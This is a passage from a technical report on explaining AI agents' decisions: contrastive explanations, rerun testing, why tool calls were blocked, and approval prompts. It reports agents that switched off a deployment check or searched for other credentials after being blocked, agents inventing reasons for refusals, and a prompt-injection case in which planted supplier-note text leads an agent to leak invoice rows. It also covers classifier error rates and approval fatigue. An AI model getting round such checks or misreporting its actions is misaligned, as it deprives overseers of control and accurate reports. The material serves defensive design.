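Some systems, such as planners, can work out the alternative themselves. A planner is a program that takes a list of possible actions, a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions about the plans, 89.9% of which they classed as contrastive.

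That figure overstates how often people had a particular alternative in mind. In the largest group, 75 questions, people asked why an action was used in the plan "rather than not being used", a contrast that a researcher can add to almost any why-question. In another 35, they asked why the plan used one action and not another. In only 19 did they ask why an action was missing from the whole plan or from a certain period.

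To answer a question, the software adds the user's alternative to the planning problem as a requirement and solves the problem again. In the paper's example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. In the original 20.003-minute plan, Jerry carries both pallets while Tom prepares the shelves. A user asks why Tom does not load the second pallet. The software replaces the loading action with a version that also records who has loaded what, and adds "Tom has loaded the second pallet" to the goal, so the planner can no longer reach the goal without that action. In the paper's notation, the original problem Π becomes Π × φ, where φ is the user's demand. Every plan for the new problem must also be valid for the old one.

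The new plan takes 23.502 minutes. The user sees both plans side by side with the differences highlighted, and can conclude that Tom could have loaded the pallet, but the job would have taken about 3.5 minutes longer. If the new plan had been faster, the user would have found a weakness in the original. The user can also add more demands and compare again.

A plan that is forced to include the action a user asked about may fit the wording of the question but miss its point. For example, when a user asks why Tom did not prepare shelf 4, the planner has him prepare it, but Jerry then delivers both pallets as before, without using that shelf. Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter version in which the action must contribute to the goal. The resulting plan takes 29.003 minutes, and in it Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and then picks it up again. Probably no user had this in mind,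 so someone still has to ask what the shelf was meant for.

The nurse-scheduling program by Merhout and Inclezan uses the same idea but gives broken policies as its reasons. One question it answers is why a nurse called Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February 2024. The program searches again, this time requiring that Howard has that shift. It finds a schedule in which Yanni, who prefers day shifts, has to work that night, which adds 3 penalty points. A shift with one nurse where three are needed would add 5 + (3 − 1) = 7 points, so the program goes against Yanni's preference rather than leave the shift understaffed.

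In Howard's case, however, the search did not finish within its five-second limit, and the program used the latest schedule it had found. Yet according to its explanation, with Howard on the day shift "all possible schedules would violate policies". An unfinished search can't establish that, because a longer one might have found a schedule that broke no policy. It would have been more honest to say that the program found no schedule without a violation in the time it had. A note at the end mentions other schedules that break different policies, but not the possibility of one that breaks none. In a survey of 12 people, five wanted more information about Howard's shift, and one asked for all the reasons instead of the note.

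### Contrast as a filter

A shorter method starts from a full explanation and removes what the fact and the foil have in common. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs with explicit goals, conditions and preferences arranged in a tree. For example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee can get it from the kitchen (which requires a staff card), a colleague's office or a shop.

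When asked why it fetched its own staff card, the agent gives six reasons: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a card was available, its colleague Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a borrowed one, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives two: it had its own card and preferred to use it. The filter finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil divide. Goals and conditions above that point apply to both paths, so the filter removes them. If the question contains no foil, the program finds the reasons for every action that could have replaced the actual one and combines them. The combined answer is longer but less likely to leave out the reason the person wanted.

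On 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation exceeded ten reasons. Winikoff then tested how people responded to the explanations. Each participant read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. After removing inattentive and inconsistent answers, Winikoff analysed 104 responses.

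People did not consistently prefer the shorter, contrastive explanations. They preferred them in two scenarios, preferred the full explanations in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 against 3.0 on a five-point scale for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the robot had acted correctly than people who had read nothing. People's ratings of how well they understood the system differed in only one of the six scenarios, and with that many comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance.

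A contrastive explanation can be less helpful when it uses the wrong foil. In one scenario where participants preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one gave the reason the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have thought of tossing it. The filter had also removed the fact that the pancake was ready to turn, which was perhaps what they wanted to know. He recommends letting users state the foil.

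The airline could use such a filter for the part of its workflow that programmers wrote. Small and large refunds follow the same steps until the €500 limit, so the explanation can omit those steps.

### Rerunning an agent that has no plan

A language model has no tree to filter or plan to restrict. An engineer can require the alternative in the instructions ("do not export the table"), but the result only shows that the agent can manage without exporting the table, not why it chose to export it.

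Other trained agents present the same problem. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) answers why-not questions about teams of agents that learned by trial and error. Its method simulates many runs and compares the situation in the question with runs where the team completed the task. It then uses a standard technique for simplifying logical formulas to find the smallest set of missing conditions. If a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is complete, the answer might be that task B "may" need to be completed first. The answer includes "may" because the agents act without a shared clock, so the order of two tasks is sometimes unknown.

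Boggess and colleagues only observe runs, so a condition that happens to accompany every success could look like a requirement. To find out whether it is one, an engineer has to change the condition on purpose. Because a language model can act differently on the same input, the engineer has to repeat the run many times with only that condition changed and report how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose the airline's agent says that it would not have tried to export the table if the customer had sent the booking number. The engineer sets up a copy of the workflow with invented customer data and a payment tool that moves no money. The model version, instructions and tools are the same as on Monday. The engineer runs the original message 50 times and the same message with a booking number 50 times:

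| Message | Runs | Runs in which the agent tried the export |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| With a booking number | 50 | 10 (20%) |

The difference is 60 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary if the engineer repeated the whole test, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.08, or 8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 44 to 76 points. The booking number clearly has an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

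With five runs of each kind and the same percentages (four exports against one), the engineer could conclude very little. If the booking number had no effect, five exports would split at least that unevenly by chance about one time in five.

The frequencies also limit what the engineer can say about Monday's run. With a booking number in the message, the agent would still have tried the export in about 10 of every 50 runs. So at most 10 of the 40 attempts made without a number would have happened anyway, and the missing number made the difference in at least 30, or 75%. The engineer can't tell whether Monday's attempt was one of those 30. A fair answer would be "The agent probably tried to export the table because the message had no booking number. In our tests, adding one reduced such attempts from 80% to 20%."

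Such a test can mislead in several ways. The engineer must also rerun the original message, because the recorded run may have been rare. If the agent tries the export in only 2 of 50 repeats, chance explains most of what happened. Adding a booking number also makes the message longer and more specific, so a third set of runs with an irrelevant number, such as a loyalty-card number, helps show whether the booking number itself matters. If the supplier has replaced the model since Monday, the test shows how the new model behaves.

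The engineer can start each rerun from the beginning or from the step just before the export, with the earlier tool results copied from the record. Starting late removes variation from earlier steps and uses less compute, but the engineer then can't detect a condition that would have made the agent act differently before that point.

A hundred runs are practical for an engineer investigating a recurring problem, but not for answering every customer who writes in. Most customer questions don't require them. The airline only has to apply its written rule once, with €500 in place of €640, to know that the payment would not have needed approval.

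### "Why did I not get my money on Monday?"

The foil in the refund customer's question may be that the airline sends the money on Monday morning, or that the money is in the account by Monday night. The words "get my money" suggest the second, and the airline can ask the customer if it isn't sure.

The approval is the obvious suspect, because it held up the payment from 09:12 to 14:30, which is 5 hours and 18 minutes. But the payment still left on Monday. The run left the path to the foil after that, when the bank began processing that takes 5 to 10 working days. Changing each condition in turn confirms this, assuming that there are no public holidays:

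| | Bank takes 5 to 10 working days | Bank pays instantly |
|---|---|---|
| With approval, sent at 14:30 | Following Monday at the earliest | Monday, 14:30 |
| Without approval, sent at 09:12 | Following Monday at the earliest | Monday, 09:12 |

The money would have arrived on Monday if the bank had paid instantly, even with the approval in place, but not if only the approval had been removed. So "It needed approval" is a false answer to why the money did not arrive on Monday, although the refund did need approval. It would be the right answer to why the money had not left at 09:12. The false answer could lead the customer to split the next claim into two smaller ones to avoid the approval, and wait just as long.

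The approval could have affected the arrival date in one way. If the bank treats payments after noon as the next day's, the delay cost a working day. The airline should check this before it says that the approval made no difference. If there is no such cut-off, it could write:

> Your refund did not arrive on Monday because bank processing takes 5 to 10 working days. We sent it at 14:30 that day, after our approval check delayed it by about five hours, but it would not have arrived on Monday even without that delay.

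### When several obstacles would each have been enough

Now suppose that the supervisor had approved the refund only on Tuesday. If no approval had been needed, the bank would still have taken days, and if payment had been instant, the money would still have left on Tuesday. Someone who removes one obstacle at a time will find that neither change produces the foil, and may wrongly conclude that neither obstacle mattered.

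Miller gives an example with the same structure. A second program compares the first program's label for a picture with a label written by a person, and reports a failure only if both labels are known and differ. For a spider with seven legs and no written label, both labels are unknown, so the picture passes. Correcting only the legs or adding only a written label would not change the result, so the cause is the seven legs and the missing label together. Similarly, the answer to the customer has to name both obstacles and say that removing only one would not have been enough.

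Reruns can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent never offers vouchers, its instructions don't mention them, and it has no tool to issue them. In 50 runs each, adding only the instruction might produce no vouchers, adding only the tool might produce one, and adding both might produce 43. An engineer who tested only single changes would wrongly rule out both causes. With four possible obstacles, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations to test, so it makes sense to test single changes first, then pairs, and stop at the first combination that produces the foil.

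Some obstacles never get into the record, because when one check stops a run, the later checks don't happen. If a rule blocks a refund because the customer's name doesn't match the booking, the record won't show that the amount would also have needed approval. A customer who hears only about the name will correct it, try again and run into the approval requirement. Before answering, the airline can put the corrected request through the remaining checks in a test copy of the system and tell the customer about both requirements: "Please correct the name on your request. A supervisor will then have to approve it, because it is over €500."

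## Explaining why a tool was blocked

When an agent reports that a tool was "blocked", a rule may have refused the call, the database may have timed out, or the agent may never have had the tool. An engineer who wrongly assumes that a rule refused the call can spend an hour looking for a deny rule that doesn't exist. The engineer can narrow down the cause by checking the run record to see whether the agent requested the call, whether the call started, and, if it didn't start, what refused it.

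| What happened | What the record shows | A sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A deny rule matched | A call, a refusal and the rule | "A deny rule blocked the export before it ran." |
| No rule allowed the call | A call and a refusal, but no matching deny rule | "No rule allowed the export, and nobody was there to approve it." |
| A setting removed the tool | No call, and no export tool on the list for that run | "The agent had no export tool in this run." |
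| A classifier judged the call | A call, a refusal and a verdict | "A classifier matched the export to the rule against sending data out." |
| The check itself failed | A call, a refusal, and an error in place of a verdict | "The software could not check the export, so it did not run it." |
| A sandbox or network limit applied | A call that started, then an error from the operating system or network | "The export started but could not reach the file server." |
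| The tool failed | A call that started, then an error from the tool | "The export started and failed when the database timed out." |
| The model did not call the tool | No call, though the tool was on the list | "The agent could have requested the export and did not." |

An export that times out can leave half a file behind, so if the call started, the explanation should not claim that nothing happened.

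A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. Anthropic describes it as a separate layer from Claude Code's permission rules. The sandbox can therefore stop a command from reaching a file or website even when every rule allows the command. An engineer who reads only the rules would expect the command to work.

Logs can obscure these differences. According to Anthropic, Claude Code raises its event for a failed tool only if the tool had started, so the event does not cover permission refusals, unknown tool names or invalid input. The "PermissionDenied" event occurs only when auto mode denies a call, not when a deny rule matches. A company that logged only these two events would have no record of the airline's blocked export. An explanation should not call a misspelt tool name a block, because it is a mistake in the request.

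### How a list of rules reaches a decision

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a specific rule cannot override a general one that comes earlier in that order. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the deny rule `Bash(aws *)` covers every command that starts with "aws", a program for managing Amazon's cloud services. The allow rule `Bash(aws s3 ls)` covers a single command that lists stored files. (Bash is the tool that runs commands, and the asterisk stands for any text.) When the agent requests `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code finds a match in the deny list and blocks the command without checking the allow list, even though the allow rule fits the command exactly.

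To answer why the command did not run, an engineer can work out what would happen with and without each rule. The results below assume that no ask rule matches and that a person is present to approve calls:

| | With the narrow allow rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the broad deny rule | Blocked | Blocked |
| Without the broad deny rule | Runs | Waits for approval |

The allow rule makes no difference while the deny rule is in place. The answer is therefore "A deny rule covers every aws command, and an allow rule cannot make an exception to it." The smallest change that would let the command run is to narrow or remove the deny rule. Removing it would also make all other aws commands wait for approval instead of being refused. Replacing it with deny rules for the dangerous commands is probably closer to what the engineer wants.

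The engineer can make exceptions for file paths, but only in the deny list itself. For example, after a rule that blocks every file ending in ".env", the engineer can add one that starts with an exclamation mark and exempts "sample.env".

The user, the project and the organisation can each have settings, and a deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other. If both the project and the organisation deny a command, removing the project's rule leaves the command blocked. The explanation should therefore name the settings file that contains the rule, which Claude Code lists next to each rule. Whoever controls that file can change the rule. An administrator controls an organisation's managed settings.

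The rules are also only part of the process. Anthropic lists six steps for applications built on Claude Code: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function that the application's programmers supply to decide any remaining calls. A hook can refuse a call that an allow rule matches, but it cannot approve a call that a deny rule refuses. A mod, which is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can do so in sessions with neither managed settings nor a company login. A matching deny rule is therefore a good reason to expect a refusal, but only the recorded decision proves that the rule caused it.

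Other systems use a different order. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a beta feature of a software development platform, describes a system that looks first for a project's rule, then for the group's, then for a default. A project's rule must be at least as strict as the group's. The page gives two different defaults for a tool with no rule. In its table, tools that change or delete things wait for approval, but according to a later sentence, every tool with no rule runs without asking. An engineer should test which default applies before writing "the default setting allowed it".

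### When no rule allows the call

A call can also fail because no rule mentions it. In Claude Code's default mode, a call that needs approval goes to a person or to the application's own function. In "dontAsk" mode, intended for agents that run unattended, the software refuses the call instead.

Adding an allow rule usually fixes such a refusal, but it would do nothing against a deny rule. It also doesn't help when "dontAsk" refuses a call that matches an ask rule, because the software checks ask rules before allow rules. "Denied in dontAsk mode" is therefore an incomplete explanation until someone has checked for an ask rule.

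### Tools the agent never sees

In Claude Code, the deny rules `Bash(rm *)` and `Bash` leave different records. `Bash(rm *)` keeps the tool available and blocks `rm` commands, which delete files, when the agent attempts them. `Bash` removes the tool from the model's context, the text the model works from, so the model has no Bash tool to request.

When a tool is missing from the agent's tool list, the agent cannot request it, so the record contains no refusal. An engineer who searches for one may wrongly conclude that the model chose not to use the tool. The engineer can check the tool list for the run to see whether the tool was available, and the settings to find out why it was missing. If a rule removed the export tool, the answer is "The agent could not request an export, because a rule had removed the tool." If no such rule exists, the tool may not have been installed, or the server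 that provides it may have been offline.

GitLab has a similar setting called "Always Deny", which hides the tool from the agent and never asks the user about it. But according to the documentation, an agent whose plan needs the tool receives an error message that attributes the tool's unavailability to governance policy, so the same setting may leave an error in one run and nothing in another. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent receives no tools, and an engineer could easily mistake the empty list for a ban on every tool.

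Hiding a tool avoids pointless requests but makes the result harder to explain. When someone asks the agent why it did not export the table, it can truthfully say only that it has no tool for exporting. It may instead make up a technical reason. The company can reduce this risk with a line in the agent's instructions, such as "This workflow cannot export customer data. Refer requests for exports to the data team."

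### What a classifier's verdict establishes

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call, the agent usually receives the name of the matched rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", but no written explanation, according to Anthropic. Anthropic says a person can find the refused command in a list of recent denials and run another command to print the full wording of a rule.

A "data exfiltration" label shows that the classifier matched the call to that rule, but classifiers make mistakes, so the label alone does not establish that the agent tried to steal data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. These are Anthropic's own figures for an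 earlier classifier model.

Even with an error rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes, because most calls are harmless. If 10 out of 10,000 calls are dangerous, the classifier blocks about 8 of them and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six are mistakes. If 100 of the calls are dangerous, it blocks 83 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so about one block in three is a mistake. A company can't infer from a block that the call was dangerous unless it knows how often its agents attempt something dangerous.

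The classifier makes some mistakes because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's own text or the results that tools return. Anthropic withheld these so that neither the agent nor a malicious web page could persuade it to approve something. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from the lookup or the agent invented it.

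The smallest change that would have allowed the action may be a sentence from the user. Anthropic explains that a user can lift some blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" does not permit the agent to overwrite a shared code history, because it doesn't name the branch.

Users can also create a block by writing something like "don't push". The classifier then blocks pushes that its default rules would allow. It reads the instruction from the conversation at every check, because the software doesn't store it as a rule. If the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the block disappears. So if an agent could push in the afternoon but not in the morning, the cause may be a missing message or a changed rule.

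### When the check itself fails

Auto mode may refuse a call because its classifier failed to reach a verdict. The model behind the classifier may be overloaded or return an unreadable answer, or a separate safety filter may refuse the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Anthropic's advice depends on the cause. Trying again usually works after an unreadable answer, and often works when the model is overloaded. It won't work after a refusal by the safety filter, because the same conversation will trigger the filter again. The user can instead start a new conversation or switch to a mode in which a person approves the call.

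When the filter causes a refusal, Claude Code tells the agent that the refusal is not a judgment that the action is unsafe. Before version 2.1.225, it sent the agent the same message as for a real block. Anyone explaining a refusal from an older version's record may therefore be able to say only that auto mode refused the call.

A failed check can also let a call through. Anthropic warns that if a hook crashes or times out, Claude Code normally continues as though the hook had made no decision, unless someone has configured it to block on failure. The why-not question is then why the software didn't block the call, and the answer may simply be a mistyped file path.

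### Who receives the reason

A check can send the reason for its decision to the agent, to the user or only to a log. In Claude Code, if a hook blocks a tool call, the agent receives the reason. If the hook asks for confirmation, the user normally sees the reason in the prompt. If it allows the call, the reason goes only to a debugging log. A user who asks why a tool was blocked therefore often depends on the agent to pass on the reason.

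According to Anthropic, when auto mode blocks an action, it returns the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task and not to get around the block. This keeps one mistaken block from ending a long task. But an agent that succeeds another way may never mention the refusal. The airline's agent, for example, found the booking with a narrower search and had no reason to tell the customer about the export.

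If the agent does have to explain the refusal, it needs an accurate reason to relay. Speakeasy's *Blocked tool calls get their own page the agent can reason about*, a changelog from a company that sells monitoring for agents, describes software that puts the reason for a block into the response the agent receives, so that the agent can relay that reason "instead of inventing one". The software also adds a link to a permanent page about the block. The vendor evidently considered invented reasons worth fixing, but the changelog includes no measurements of how often they occurred or whether the change stopped them. The link may be more useful than the response text, because the user can read the reason without relying on the agent's version of it.

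For the airline's blocked export, the check could return this text to the agent:

> The export did not run because a deny rule blocks exports of the whole customer table. If the user asks about the export, give only this reason. You may search for one customer at a time.

A company can't be sure the agent will obey the last sentence, so if the exact reason matters, the software should show the user a message directly from the decision record.

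### A blocked call and a withheld result

Some systems check a tool's result after the tool runs and may withhold it from the agent. The agent can then wrongly conclude that the call was refused. Larin, a user of the agent platform Archestra, reported such a case in the company's support forum. He had allowed a tool that creates issues (task-list entries) on the code-sharing site GitHub, but had set the policy for its results to "blocked". The tool created the issue, but the platform replaced the result with a note that policy had blocked the content, and the agent told him that "the issue wasn't created".

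This is one user's report, and Archestra did not confirm in the discussion that there was a fault. An Archestra employee suspected that the request had confused the model by mentioning blocked policies. Larin tried again in a new session with a plain request and posted log extracts containing the replaced result, the agent's false statement and the address of the new issue. He also said that the problem occurred with a larger model. The extracts make his explanation plausible, because nothing in the replacement text indicated that the call had succeeded.

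A user who believes such a message will probably ask again, which creates a duplicate issue or, with a refund tool, a second payment. Larin proposed telling the model whether the call had completed. The replacement text could read "The tool ran successfully. Policy withholds its result."

### What access-denied messages can teach

Cloud platforms have had to explain refusals for much longer than agents have. The documentation for Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes an explicit denial, where a policy contains a matching deny statement, from an implicit denial, where no policy either denies or allows the request. Many AWS error messages end either with "with an explicit deny in" and a type of policy, or with a statement that no policy of a certain type allows the action. An engineer can tell from the message whether adding a permission could help.

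If several types of policy deny a request, the AWS message names only one of them, and agent systems are likely to have the same gap. Someone who fixes that policy and tries again will be refused again, like the customer who corrects a name and then finds that the refund also needs approval.

Vague messages can also weaken security. In 2017, Tianyin Xu and colleagues studied how system administrators resolved access-denied problems. Many worked by trial and error and granted more access than was needed, which the researchers attributed partly to messages that contained too little information. Similarly, an engineer who learns only that an agent's `aws s3 ls` command was "blocked" may delete rules until it works, and so remove protection from every other `aws` command.

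### How much of the rule to disclose

The argument against giving detailed reasons is that they can help someone, who may be the agent itself, look for another route. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that failed a check before a software deployment and tried again with the check switched off, and another that got a login error and searched for other credentials. But a login error usually contains very little detail, so the second case is also evidence that a vague message does not stop an agent from looking for another route. Claude Code relies partly on a limit on the number of blocks. After three in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and a person, if one is present, has to decide what to do.

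In 2004, Apu Kapadia, Geetanjali Sampemane and Roy Campbell proposed a way to give useful feedback without revealing everything. Their system, Know, works out what a user could do to gain access, then uses a second policy to decide which of these options to show the user. AWS takes a simpler approach for certain errors, encoding the details so that only people with a separate permission can decode them.

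How much detail to give depends on whether the reader could use it to defeat the rule's purpose. A customer who learns the exact amount that triggers a fraud check can stay just below it. An engineer who learns that a deny rule covers the customer table still can't export the table, as long as the database enforces the same restriction. The engineer also needs this information to find another way to do the work. The airline can give the engineer the full rule and share the fraud limit only with the staff who maintain it, unless the law entitles the customer to more.

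If the airline hides a rule by calling the refusal a "technical error", the reader will report a fault to the wrong team or keep trying. A brief message can still make clear that a policy blocked the request, whether anything took effect, and who can review the decision.

### Two messages about the blocked export

Suppose an engineer asks why the agent did not export the customer table. A weak message would be:

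> I couldn't export the customer table because of a security restriction. Please contact support if the problem continues.

"Security restriction" could describe most of the events in the table at the start of this section, and "if the problem continues" suggests a temporary fault. The engineer still doesn't know whether any data left the database or whether the customer got the refund. A good message, written from the run record, would be:

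> On Monday at 09:10, the agent asked to export the whole customer table. Our deny rule for that table blocked the request before it ran, so the agent exported no data. It then found the booking by searching for one customer, and the refund went ahead. Repeating the request or adding an allow rule will not help. If you need the export, the person to ask is the data protection manager, who is responsible for the rule. The record does not show why the agent requested the whole table, and we have not tested whether the export would work without the rule.

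## Explaining why human approval was required

Unlike a blocked call, a call awaiting approval may still run, and two people need an explanation while it is pending. The approver has to decide whether the call should run, and the requester wants to know why nothing has happened yet.

### What the approver and the requester need

The approver first needs the exact action and its arguments, the values the agent has filled in, such as the amount and the account. A command alone may reveal very little. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that uninformative approval prompts, which showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, played a part in 31 of them.

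An approver needs to know what will change and whether anyone can undo it. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), design guidance from Amazon Web Services, includes a sample request to release new checkout software. According to the request, traffic will move to the new version over about 10 minutes, and the user can return to the old one for 24 hours. An approver can reasonably take more risk with such a release than with permanently deleting a database.

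The approver needs to know which rule required approval, because it indicates what to check. The approver also needs the facts the agent relied on, because a refund can look correct but be based on a misread fare. The request should also make clear what each choice permits. In Claude Code's prompt for the command `npm test`, one "yes" runs the command once, while another also saves a rule that allows similar commands in later sessions. Anthropic says the software offers such lasting options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

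The requester needs to know which rule required approval, who decides, how long the decision will take and what would have avoided the wait. The time estimate should be based on records of earlier approvals. The last item is most useful to someone who can act on it. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific workflows, agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. A scientist who knows this can keep files in the workflow and data directories and avoid the next request.

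### What triggered the request

Claude Code's documented prompt for `npm test` contains the line "This command requires approval", which the user can already tell from the question below it, "Do you want to proceed?" The line does not give the reason, since it would be true whether a rule named the command, no rule mentioned it, or the software could not analyse it. GitLab's approval card shows the tool's name, a description of the action and two buttons, but the documentation lists no field for the rule that required approval.

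Most requests have one of six triggers, and each needs its own sentence:

| Trigger | An honest sentence | What would have avoided the request |
|---|---|---|
| An amount over a limit | "This refund is €640, and refunds over €500 need a supervisor." | A refund of €500 or less |
| An irreversible action | "This permanently deletes the customer's account. We ask before every permanent deletion." | A reversible step, such as suspending the account |
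| Untrusted content | "The agent read an email from outside the airline before it proposed this payment." | Working only from the airline's own data |
| Low confidence | "The classifier could not determine reliably whether this tool sends data outside the airline." | A clearer description of the tool |
| A default for anything unlisted | "No rule mentions this tool, so the software asks." | A rule that allows the tool |
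| A command the software could not analyse | "This command is too long for the software to analyse." | Several shorter commands |

The refund waits for approval because of its amount, but a command can also wait because the software can't analyse it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code always prompts for commands over 10,000 characters because they exceed what its analysis can parse, even if they only read files and would normally run without approval. A prompt that reads only "This command requires approval" could make a harmless command look dangerous, or lead a busy approver to accept several pages of code that nobody has checked. If the prompt included the reason, that the command is too long to analyse, the approver could refuse it and ask the agent for shorter ones.

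Low confidence is also easy to misreport as high risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model classifies tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. The software asks the user when no rule covers a tool, the classification fails, or the model's confidence is below 0.6. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below that threshold. Yet when Yan had the model classify 10 difficult tools repeatedly, it gave inconsistent labels for what 5 of them do. The lack of a low-confidence warning therefore doesn't show that the classification was right.

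Untrusted content can change what the agent is trying to do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the approver can catch the problem only by learning where the file's contents came from.

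### Descriptions written by the agent

Claude Code's prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", above the command. Across agent systems, such descriptions can come from the tool's maker, a fixed template or the agent itself. They help people who can't read a long command or don't recognise a tool's name. An agent can also explain how the command serves the user's task, which a template can't do.

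A description that the agent writes before acting has the same weaknesses as its other self-reports. If the agent wrongly assumes that a folder contains only temporary files, it will describe the deletion as "Remove temporary files", and the approver will make the same mistake. An attacker who has redirected the agent may also have influenced its description. In the invoice case, the agent could write "Send the summary to the auditor", which is wrong only about what the file contains.

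The real arguments must therefore appear beside the description, and the software should copy them from the call it is about to run. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that takes the tool, file and recipient from a recorder that never uses the agent's account. Their design also calls for a new check if the arguments change after the review. They cite Yang Wang's work on "approval laundering", which shows that the action that runs can differ from the one a person approved.

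Cloudscape recommends putting a tool's parameters in an expandable section to keep the request compact. That is reasonable for technical details, but the amount and the recipient should be visible without a click. The agent's text also needs a label, such as "The agent describes this as", so the approver doesn't mistake it for the software's own finding.

### How people respond to approval requests

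Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A careful reader would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless with prompts. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they noticed a danger.

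Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default on several plans. Even so, the decline within sessions fits older research on habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs resemble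 familiar ones.

Surveys suggest that people choose which requests to read. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. 76.6% said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

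People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code approved four sensitive types of action without close review less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that such changes give people something concrete to check. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so people may pay less attention than they said.

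Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. A third set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The first group blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the second 53.9% and the third 39.6%.

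The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most of these decisions. They saw fewer prompts than the first group (about 11 each, compared with 18) but approved more of the unrequested actions in them (66.8%, compared with 40.3%). Fatigue from the number of prompts can't explain that difference. The comparison is imperfect because only people who had chosen "ask" saw those prompts, and Yan assigned some later participants directly to the third group.

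Supervision can also narrow what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising agents that operated websites made people less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. Thirteen participants said they had to infer why the agent had made its choices, which is another reason to include the facts it relied on.

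### What a better request can change

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a request matters. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of an approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
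| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version included the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The log also contained all the facts behind that sentence, but an approver reading the log had to connect them.

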